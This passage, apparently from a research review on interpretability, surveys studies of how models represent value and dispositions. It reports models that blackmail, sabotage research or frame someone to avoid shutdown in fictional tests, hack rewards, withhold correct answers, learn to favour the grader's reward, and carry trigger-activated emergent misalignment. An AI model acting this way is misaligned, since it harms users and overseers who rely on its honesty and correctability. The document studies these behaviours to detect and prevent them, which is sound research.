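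|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 69% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 71% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.75 | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.61 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 78% |

In every model except the largest, the axis predicted the model's answers better than it predicted the correct answers. Gemma-2-9B did no better than guessing on this task, yet the axis predicted its answers perfectly.

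The axis seems to represent positivity as well as agreement. Supporting a statement and calling it right are both ways of agreeing with it, so those results could mean that the axis represents only agreement. The headlines are evidence against this, and so is a test in which the model saw a row of Xs followed by two words and had to choose one. Choosing a word doesn't involve agreeing with anything, but steering along the axis still pushed the model towards the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect". Its choices didn't measurably change in neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana".

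The word test doesn't cleanly separate positive value from agreement, because some of the positive words, including "correct", also express agreement. A better test would use statements such as "Cruelty is wrong", which most models would agree with even though the subject is unpleasant. The neutral pairs help check that steering doesn't move choices at random, but there were only 20, and a scale of good and bad wouldn't be expected to favour apples over bananas. A common currency should also reflect any preference the model has between two neutral things, and this test can't show whether the axis does.

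The axis strongly affects reasoning, whatever mixture it represents. When Lu and colleagues pushed the model to accept the claim that "ice" comes before "house", it argued that the letter i comes before h. When asked about toads and frogs, it cited the differences between them if pushed towards "no" and their classification if pushed towards "yes". In open-ended debates, two thirds of its arguments were sound under the strongest push towards opposition, and just over a third under the strongest push towards support. A developer who reads the sales assistant's reasoning might therefore find a sensible argument for a conclusion that the model reached for other reasons.

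### Moral, grammatical and economic value

A model with only one scale should confuse different kinds of good. *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tested this with 17 actions, from donating a kidney to selling fake cancer drugs, each described in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. Grammar and morality were rated separately. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.05, but Qwen2.5-7B's had a correlation of 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model rated the grammar of an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at −3.8 and that of an error-free sentence about paying for clean water at 9.3.

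In a second set of sentences, each action took place near an object with a known price, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings and only 0.24 with the real prices. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano did better, with correlations of 0.46 with its moral ratings and 0.60 with the prices, and none of the closed models confused morality with grammar. Cho and colleagues compared the economic ratings with shop prices, not with people's ratings, so the results don't rule out that people make some of the same mistakes.

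The models don't seem to have just one scale, though, because the confusion ran mainly in one direction. Bad morals lowered the ratings for grammar and price, but bad grammar barely affected the models' moral ratings, which closely matched people's. Cho and colleagues also found a difference-in-means direction for morality and reversed the model's activity along it:

h′ = h − 2(h·v)v

where v has length 1. The models' ratings of grammar and price then became more accurate. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgments. Reversal is a harsher intervention than ordinary ablation, however, which subtracts the component only once and didn't reliably change the moral ratings themselves.

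Larger models were no less prone to the confusion than smaller ones, but models from the same family tended to resemble each other. Cho and colleagues suggest that the details of training may matter more than size. All these models learned by gradient descent, so a uniform learning rule evidently doesn't determine how distinct different kinds of good remain in a model.

### Expecting to succeed

The clearest evidence for one reusable signal comes from the value axis, a direction for "this is going well" that Jiang and colleagues built from guessing games with hidden rules. It had an AUROC above 0.95 on new rules, but the direction differs between layers. The early-layer directions are nearly at right angles to those from after layer 13. Jiang and colleagues mostly used layer 21.

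A tendency to agree can't explain this axis. After Qwen3-8B had worked on a competition problem, Jiang and colleagues asked it whether its answer was correct. The reading on the axis was higher when the model replied "yes" than "no". When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the reading was higher for "no". The effect of steering also reversed between the two questions, so steering changed the model's stated confidence and not just its tendency to say yes.

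The axis also links unrelated tasks. Jiang and colleagues took models trained with DPO to prefer a particular word, which had also raised the word's reading on the axis, and gave them programming problems with instructions to use that word when naming variables. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as the original model did when the researchers steered it upwards along the axis. Other words had no such effect. Models trained to avoid a word wrote longer programs when they had to use it. A word like "grapefruit" has no bearing on whether a program works, so one scale does seem to apply across several domains.

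*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (2026) reached a similar result from a different starting point. It used rewards and punishments to train several models in a maze made of emoji with no obvious emotional meaning. The directions for rewarded and punished routes were nearly opposite. Adding the punishment direction made the models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack excessively and refuse requests. Adding it had the same effects on models that had never trained on the maze, so the training must have used a scale that was already there, as the argument from reuse predicts.

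In ordinary conversations, the value axis seems to track confidence more than approval. Across more than 57,000 user requests, its value was highest for narrow ones, such as extracting a figure from a text, and lowest for politically sensitive questions, such as whether Taiwan is part of China. The base model, before post-training, showed no such pattern. Extracting a figure is a task with a clear way to succeed, but it isn't morally better than discussing Taiwan. The detailed results come mostly from one model with 8 billion weights, and because the axis was built from guessing games, it may include quirks of those games.

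### Coordinates that predict a correct answer

A model's representation of expected success might also be concentrated in a few neurons (here, coordinates of the residual stream), as *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* argues. A small network was trained to predict from one layer's activity whether the model would answer correctly. After the inputs it weighted least were removed, leaving less than 1% of the coordinates, its predictions were about as good as with all of them.

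Those predictions were only moderately accurate when made before the model began to answer, with an average AUROC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62. By the end of the answer, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8.

The most striking results come from silencing these coordinates in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics. The model normally solved 75.2% of the problems on a standard test.

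| Layer | Top 1% of value neurons silenced | Random 1% silenced | 1% chosen by Wanda silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

Silencing the value neurons in layer 2 cut accuracy on school mathematics from 93.0% to 52.8% but hardly affected factual recall, where accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another. According to the study, these results suggest that the neurons are specifically related to reward.

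That conclusion is doubtful. Losing an estimate of its own success might make a model persist with bad approaches or give up on good ones, but it shouldn't reduce the model's accuracy to 1.2%. The study warns that the chosen neurons may overlap with unusually active coordinates. Silencing those could damage the model in general, much as switching off the keystone neurons did in Ji and colleagues' experiments. If the same few coordinates are always unusually active, the overlap would also explain why the value neurons have similar positions across datasets and in models with a common origin.

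General damage could spare factual recall too, because factual answers are short. Suppose the damage spoils 1% of tokens at random, and one spoiled token ruins an answer. A 300-token solution would then survive about 5% of the time, and a five-token answer about 95% of the time. Comparing long and short answers within mathematics would help test this explanation, and so would a control that silences the coordinates with the largest activity.

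The study has better evidence that models carry information about their progress in some form. It trained a second probe to detect sudden changes in the chance of success, then used it to choose among four candidate next steps. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing a step at random. This shows that the information is useful, but not that only a few coordinates hold it.

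### Pleasant and unpleasant

Emotions may provide another common scale, since they also mark things as good or bad in every area of life. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied Claude Sonnet 4.5. To get a vector for each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters feeling that emotion, averaged the model's activity over those stories, and subtracted the average for all emotions. The main direction of variation among these vectors ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. It accounted for 26% of the variation and correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are.

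Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this arrangement surprising, because a simple model of word meanings might show it too. It is also mainly an arrangement of concepts. The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, so they can reflect the user's distress in one sentence and the assistant's sympathy in the next. When the researchers looked for a lasting emotional state specific to one speaker, their best probe responded to messy examples with little emotional content.

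Two open models have a similar scale, but at different depths. In *Where Do Models Find Happiness*, van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis in Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The highest correlations with people's ratings of pleasantness were 0.76 and 0.83. In Apertus-8B, the scale was absent from the first half of the network, then emerged quickly. In Gemma-4-E4B, it was strongest before the middle, then largely stopped being the main direction of variation. The direction also changed from layer to layer within each model. Van der Ben and colleagues didn't steer the models, so their results don't show whether either model uses the scale.

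Models may process good and bad news at different depths. Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, gave three small models matched sentences about events such as being accepted or rejected by a PhD programme, then copied activity from these runs into a run on a neutral version. Bad news had its greatest effect 14 to 27% of the way through the network, and good news 53 to 66% of the way through. These depths are tentative, because Venkatesh measured the effects partly by how likely the models were to reply with supposedly negative words, most of which were neutral, such as "okay" and "noted".

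Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, provides stronger evidence that models rely on a direction for pleasantness. Radwan built the direction from about 450 short texts covering eight emotions and a neutral category. Removing it from every layer made three models worse at judging whether sentences were positive or negative. Accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and by 37.2 for Qwen3-8B, which did no better than chance afterward. Removing random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points. Qwen3-8B therefore depended almost entirely on this direction for the task, while Llama-3-8B had other ways of doing it.

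The same method also found directions for pleasantness in networks that other developers had trained separately on images and sounds. This fits the idea that general learners tend to develop a scale of good and bad whatever their data. But the method failed in seven tests on categorical concepts, such as types of object. Pleasantness may be unusually easy to find because it comes in degrees and varies so much between texts, so these results give little reason to expect that honesty would be as easy to find.

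### Which signals affect choice?

A single scale of good and bad should influence decisions, but the value axis fails the simplest test of this. Raising the axis's reading on one item in a user's list didn't make the model choose that item more often, and pushing the reading strongly in either direction made the model choose it less often. DPO raised the axis's readings only where the assistant itself wrote the preferred word, and left those in the user's message almost unchanged.

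A second direction from the same guessing games did affect choice. Jiang and colleagues built this "boundary axis" by comparing the model's activity on the first paragraph that satisfied the rule with its activity on the next one, after the user had approved the first. When they raised an item's reading on this axis, the model chose it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how likely something is to earn approval, while the value axis represents the assistant's confidence in its own course. The effect is modest and the test covered only ten words, but the result suggests that a single model can keep these two kinds of evaluation partly separate.

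Emotion vectors had larger effects on stated preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They turned the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Adding the vector for "blissful" to the description of an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons against another would win about 77% of them with "blissful" added and about 15% with "hostile" added. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that best predicted the model's original preferences also changed them most.

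The model made these choices by answering a question about its preferences, without having to carry out the activities. However, Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors also affect conduct, including rates of blackmail and reward hacking. Steering may also change what the model takes an activity to involve. If an added sense of bliss makes a fraud look like a happy occasion, the model may choose it even if its values about fraud haven't changed.

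The different signals may become more closely related in more capable models. *AI Wellbeing* (2026) reports that several independent measures of what is good or bad for a model agree more as models grow. In the models researchers have examined in detail, though, a direction for "good" may represent expected success, agreement, approval or pleasantness, so a developer has to test which one.

Even a perfect measure of expected success would not show what the model is trying to achieve. Jiang and colleagues' games rewarded dashes, gemstones and chess terms, and the same axis worked for all of them. Two sales assistants could have identical value axes, yet one could have a high reading when it tells the customer about the accident and the other when it hides the accident. They would differ in whatever sets their goals, which the axis doesn't contain.

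The axis could still help the developer find out which kind of assistant the dealer has. The developer could have the model process two replies as its own, one that mentions the accident and one that conceals it, and compare the readings. If concealment scored higher across many customers and wordings, the model would probably be treating a sale as success. Jiang and colleagues propose auditing models in roughly this way, but leave open whether a model trained to misbehave would give its bad actions higher readings.

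## How trained dispositions spread across domains

A model can judge its own prospects accurately and still lie, so researchers also study dispositions directly, by training a model in one domain and testing its conduct in others. Suppose the developer trains the car dealer's sales assistant to tell car buyers the truth, with no examples about medicines. If the assistant also becomes more truthful about medicines, honesty in the two domains relies on some shared mechanism. If it doesn't, each domain may have its own mechanism, or there may be a single mechanism that only some contexts activate. Conduct alone can't distinguish these cases.

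### Insecure code and broad misconduct

The best-known example of a disposition spreading comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. For example, it said that AIs should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6% of the time on a wider set they had fixed in advance, while the original model almost never did.

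Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code when the user said it was for a security class. Flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which seems to depend on what the reply implies about the assistant's intentions. The misaligned models also still refused most harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them, so the disposition that spread was at least partly separate from the disposition to refuse.

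In another version of the experiment, the model was trained on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when a question included the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time when it didn't, so tests without the trigger would have missed the problem. With the trigger, the misconduct was as broad as before, which suggests that a particular context switches on one general mechanism.

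*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) describes a cognitive pattern as a computation that influences a model's actions and that particular contexts can activate. A developer who wants to localize a disposition may therefore need to find both the computation and whatever activates it.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that training on insecure code erodes the alignment a model already had. It compares three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the version tuned to follow instructions, and one trained on insecure code. If erosion is the cause, the model lost a general disposition, and no new one spread across domains. But erosion can hardly be the whole explanation, because OpenAI researchers later produced emergent misalignment in models without safety training, which had much less alignment to lose. Erosion would also have to depend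 on the user's stated purpose, since training on insecure code requested for a security class did not cause emergent misalignment.

### A direction shared by different kinds of bad training

Later experiments produced the same effect with much smaller changes to the model. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only 0.5 billion weights. In one larger model, a single rank-1 adapter was enough. This is a small addition to one weight matrix W, which changes the matrix's output from Wh to

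Wh + b(a·h)

where a and b are learned vectors. The adapter computes one number from its input, a·h, and adds that multiple of b to the output.

An adapter this small can't contain much knowledge of how to behave badly in finance, politics and family life. That knowledge must already have been in the model, and the adapter must have made it more likely to influence the answers. So even when researchers know exactly which weights the training changed, they may have found only what makes the model use that knowledge, not where the knowledge is stored.

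Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) examined a model with nine such adapters in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*. Six contributed to misconduct in general, and two only to misconduct in the domain of the training data. Removing a difference-in-means direction taken from one misaligned model also made other models, trained on different data and with larger adapters, behave much better. Several kinds of bad training had therefore pushed the models in a similar direction, as the argument from feature reuse predicts.

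*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a follow-up by the same group, examines why a model would learn to behave badly everywhere when the training data only required bad medical advice. The researchers trained a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. The general solution fitted the training data better for a given size of change to the weights, and small disturbances affected it less. When the researchers dropped the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution drifted back towards the general one.

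This is some of the best evidence that uniform learning can concentrate a disposition in one shared mechanism. Training reached the general solution first because the pretrained model already had a mechanism for misbehaving across domains, and using it took a smaller change than learning to misbehave only in medicine. The learning rule does not itself favor general misconduct. The same reasoning may not hold for values that lack an existing general mechanism, where separate local changes might be easier to learn.

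### Character as a shared cause

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for the existing mechanism. They compared GPT-4o's activity before and after harmful fine-tuning to find features that had become more active. They called the feature with the strongest influence on misalignment the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it in the misaligned models improved their behaviour. A few hundred examples of good behaviour were enough to restore a misaligned model.

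Bad training may change which character the model plays. Pretraining teaches a model to write as many kinds of people, including swindlers, and post-training makes a helpful assistant the default. If training on insecure code makes a malicious character more probable, the model's behavior will change in every domain, because that character acts differently from the assistant in all of them. The domains would then share the mechanism that selects a character, while the details of how that character sells cars or gives medical advice could be anywhere in the network.

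Anthropic's work on persona vectors supports this account. In *Persona Vectors*, Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They derived a vector for each of three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts) by comparing the model's activity when it was instructed to show the trait with its activity when it was instructed to avoid it. They then fine-tuned the models on many datasets and measured how far each one had moved along each vector. The further a model had moved along a trait's vector, the more strongly it showed that trait after fine-tuning, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97.

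Vectors built from contrasting instructions can represent obedience instead of the trait, as Jongwook Han and colleagues found with Schwartz's values. The fine-tuned models in this study, however, showed the trait without being instructed to, so the vectors are less likely to reflect mere obedience. But the study covers only three traits in two small models.

Another direction seems to measure how closely a model resembles its usual self. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu, Gallagher and colleagues had three open-weight models play 275 characters and recorded the models' activity for each one. The main direction of variation ran from characters like the standard assistant to very different ones, such as ghosts and hermits. Base models had a similar direction. Conversations about philosophy, or with emotionally vulnerable users, tended to move the models away from the assistant end,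 and models farther from that end were more likely to behave harmfully. Keeping activity along this direction within its normal range roughly halved harmful replies to prompts that asked the model to play a bad character, with little loss of ability.

Even the name of the character a model plays can affect its behavior. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional dilemma in which it could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the story gave the AI a randomly chosen name than when it called the AI Claude, although the rate was still quite high for Claude. The researchers suggest that the model treats the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. Its good conduct was evidently tied in part to the character of Claude, and carried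 over less well to a character with another name.

This gives the developer another possible explanation of the sales assistant's lie. The assistant may have a sound disposition to be honest in its usual character, but the dealer's instructions may make it act more like a pushy salesman from a novel. A search that compared honest and dishonest replies might then find the difference between the two characters, and honesty is only part of that difference.

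### Conduct that stays in its context

Good conduct doesn't always spread as easily as bad conduct. Kutasov and colleagues studied a set of tests in which a model acts on its own in a fictional company and can advance its goal, or avoid a shutdown, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in nearly the same situations, but misconduct on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

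Results were much better when the AI's replies explained the ethical reasons for its choice instead of just ignoring the opportunity. In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI itself has no decision to make.

| Training data | Approximate size | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
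| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size. It also gave the best overall result on a separate, broader automated audit of misbehaviour. Training on test-like cases didn't reduce misalignment on held-out audits, so a developer who trained only on those cases would get an excellent test score and a model that still misbehaved elsewhere. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such cases and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, though the two models also differ in other ways.

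The quality of the replies explains much of the benefit. To make the advice data, a model drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act. Without the rewriting step, misconduct was 19%, so the advice format alone isn't enough. Something in the content must influence the model's own choices, and the researchers think it is the principles behind the advice. The experiment measured only conduct, so it doesn't show whether those principles have a shared location in the network.

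Other training data that barely resembled the tests also helped. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations. The character account would predict this result, since the stories change what the model expects an AI to be like.

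One of the smaller results suggests that a model's good conduct can depend on morally irrelevant details of its context. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all the safety training consisted of conversations without tools, such as functions for sending an email. Kutasov and colleagues added tool definitions and more varied background instructions to these conversations, but left the user's request unchanged. The tools were never useful for the task, yet the model improved faster on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Some of its good conduct had apparently depended on the absence of tools. The researchers varied the tools and the instructions together, so the tools may not account for all of the improvement.

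An earlier Anthropic experiment found a similar division. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks. Learning to cheat also led the model to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging safety research. Ordinary safety training in conversations then made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

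Lindsey describes this as a general problem, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This observation comes from people who work with the models every day, which makes it stronger evidence than another result from a small model, but Lindsey does not report how often this happens.

Good conduct can also spread. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that reinforcement learning on realistic situations calling for truthfulness, openness to correction and similar traits improved models on many other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with their own training data. In GPT-OSS-20B, the benefits carried over to new domains and to general alignment benchmarks, and the model resisted prompts that asked it to play a harmful character.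 The results were much weaker in two other open models. Samyani and Jozdien think their synthetic data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models have less room to improve. Since the same kind of training had such different effects across models, whether a disposition spreads depends on more than the value being taught.

### Refusal: one direction or several?

Researchers have mapped the refusal of harmful requests in more detail than any other disposition. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model's activity, they found a direction that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, and changing the activity along it was enough to change whether the model refused. The requests covered many subjects, so a disposition that applies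 across domains initially seemed to have a single compact location.

Using a different search, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that affect refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, they optimised directions for their effect on refusal instead of averaging over examples. They also found cones of directions. A cone is the set of all combinations of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and every direction inside it affected refusal. They showed that two directions at right angles can still interfere, because later layers can combine them. They therefore used a stricter test of independence, which checks whether changing one direction alters the effect of the other, and several directions still passed.

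Some of what looked like refusal may be recognition of harm. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports separate directions in the same model for a value concept, whether a request is harmful, and a disposition, whether the model refuses it. Changing the harmfulness direction altered how the model classified the request, while changing the refusal direction could make the model refuse a request it still classified as harmless.

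In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, such as declining an unsafe request or one with missing information. Each had a geometrically distinct direction. But steering along any of them had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. A researcher could therefore have counted one direction or eleven, depending on whether they looked only at the effect on refusal rates or compared the directions themselves.

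A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has separate detectors for fraud, weapons and privacy violations, and refuses when their readings add up to more than 1:

fraud + weapons + privacy > 1

Adding 2 to the fraud reading makes the model refuse everything, including a request for a cake recipe, but that doesn't mean its refusals about weapons are stored in the fraud detector. A single number later in the network, the sum, also controls every refusal. A researcher who found the sum could fully control this behaviour, but would have learned nothing about what the model regards as fraud, or how it would respond to a kind of harm that none of the three detectors covers.

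Real models can have a similar arrangement. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 questions with two possible answers, all of which it answered correctly. When a statement before the question suggested that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the level of guessing. The model was withholding the right answer without openly refusing. The researchers traced most of the effect to one refusal feature, but this feature acted together with others that detect harm. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it contains a separate term for each pair of features in them:

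score = (refusal + other query features) · (harm + other key features)

In the relevant heads, the term for refusal and harm was negative, which lowered the heads' attention to the correct answer. The refusal feature therefore controlled the behaviour only in combination with the harm features and the heads that connected them. Saying that the disposition is stored in the refusal feature would leave out most of the mechanism.

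The same caution applies to the toxic persona and the directions behind emergent misalignment. If one direction controls behavior in many domains, that is good evidence that the pathways for those domains meet somewhere. They may meet before the domain-specific processing, as with a feature that selects a character, or after it, as with a final decision to refuse. The details that distinguish an honest answer from a misleading one in a given subject can still be spread over the rest of the network. To support the claim that the direction stores the disposition, researchers would have to show that removing the direction also removes those details.

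A shared control point is still very useful. The developer could monitor it for signs that the sales assistant has taken on a bad character, even in conversations about subjects nobody has tested. But if the assistant lies about accidents because of a habit specific to car sales, its character may look normal while it lies.

### How reinforcement spreads a trait

Training can also spread a disposition that nobody meant to reward. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

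change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

Here s is how strongly a reply shows the trait, and ω is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if replies with more of the trait tend to become more probable. The second term covers changes in s for the same reply, and it is zero for any trait that can be judged from the text alone.

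Suppose 30% of the sales assistant's replies are pushy, and one training step makes those replies 1.14 times as probable and the rest 0.94 times as probable. The covariance between pushiness and these multipliers is 0.3 × 1.14 − 0.3 = 0.042, so the share of pushy replies rises to 34.2%. This can happen even if the reward has nothing to do with pushiness, as long as pushy replies happened to have some other feature that earned reward.

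Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on a version of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion weights, which they trained to solve arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. They rewarded only correct answers and varied how often the suggestion was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. They measured sycophancy by how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model's answers towards it. The equation's running estimate closely matched the measured change during training. This match mostly confirms that the calculation was done correctly, since the equation follows from the definitions and needs the probabilities after each step. The equation doesn't predict which traits will spread.

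For an internal trait, the second term makes localization harder because a network may represent the same trait along a different direction after an update, so the old direction would no longer measure it. Soubki and colleagues avoided this by training only the layers after the one they measured. Ordinary training also updates the measured layer and those before it, so the direction may change.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a related framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including working out what will be rewarded and doing that.

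A made-up example shows why. Suppose each training step in which a strategy earns reward multiplies its odds by 1.1, and the developer runs 100 steps. If all 100 use one environment, a trick that works only there and a strategy that works everywhere both have their odds multiplied by about 13,800, so whichever was more common at the start stays more common. If the developer divides the steps evenly among ten environments, each local trick earns reward in only ten steps, and its odds grow by a factor of about 2.6. The general strategy earns reward in all ten environments, so its odds still grow by a factor of about 13,800. It would overtake the local tricks even if it started 1,000 times rarer.

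*Physics of RL* reached a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for it to prevail, and the boundary was roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. Such models assume that a general strategy learned in one environment transfers to the others. Training also can't reinforce a strategy that the model never tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives, since reward can act only on those that appear during exploration.

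If the prediction is right, varied training should produce motives that use the same machinery across domains. A strategy that works in every environment has to receive information from each one and influence what the model does there. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* similarly describes motivations as high-level features that come between a model's inputs and the lower-level features that select tokens. A developer would then do better to look for motives among these high-level features than among neurons specific to cars or medicine.

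But the general motive might not be honesty. A sales assistant trained in many domains could learn to tell the truth in all of them, or it could learn to give whatever answer the grader would approve of. The two motives would look the same wherever the grader rewards the truth. Varied training might therefore make a motive easier to localize and also more likely to be the wrong one.

The evidence that this happens in real models is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no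 such effect. The models and their training differ too much for either result to refute the other, and neither experiment varied only the number of environments.

Training in varied environments may also fail to produce a general strategy if the model can easily tell them apart. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when training alternates between objectives, the result depends on how distinguishable the environments are and how much pressure there is to share circuitry. A model may become a generalist, learn a separate policy for each context, or keep switching strategies as training goes on. Claude's safety training did not involve tools but its later work did, so it could easily tell the two contexts apart. If the developer trains the sales assistant for honesty only in conversations that look like tests, the assistant could learn to be honest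 only in those.

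## Changing the training so that functions separate

In most of the experiments so far, researchers took the training as given and searched the finished network. They can also change the training so that a function develops in a part of the network they choose. This is the most direct test of whether uniform learning makes values hard to localize. If functions learned from the same data separate more cleanly under a different learning rule or architecture, uniformity caused some of the mixing. If the functions stay mixed, they probably depend on each other.

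### Gradient routing

In ordinary gradient descent, every example can adjust every weight. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, dropped this feature of uniform training. The developer first labels some of the data and reserves some weights for it. The network computes the gradients as usual, but the update includes a mask:

new weight = old weight − η × mask × gradient

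For a labelled example, the mask is 1 for the reserved weights and 0 for the others, so only the reserved weights learn from it. Unlabelled examples can update all the weights. After training, the developer deletes the reserved weights and tests what the network can no longer do. (Cloud and colleagues masked the gradients flowing back through a layer's activity, while some later versions mask the gradients of the weights, as in this formula.)

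In their simplest experiment, Cloud and colleagues used a network that compresses pictures of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then redraws them. Normally, a compression learned from the digits 0 to 4 also works well for 5 to 9, so the two groups share features. Cloud and colleagues routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the last 16, with a penalty on large values. They then trained a new decoder on the last 16 numbers alone. It could redraw 5 to 9, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Since the digits had not changed, the task didn't require the two groups to share features.

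Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single coordinate of the residual stream in a language model with 303 million weights. Words they had not routed, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that coordinate. They call this absorption. Once the reserved part of the network has features that help with related text, the network makes fewer errors on that text, so training does less to build the same features elsewhere. Absorption would be useful for localizing values, because nobody can label every lie in a model's training data.

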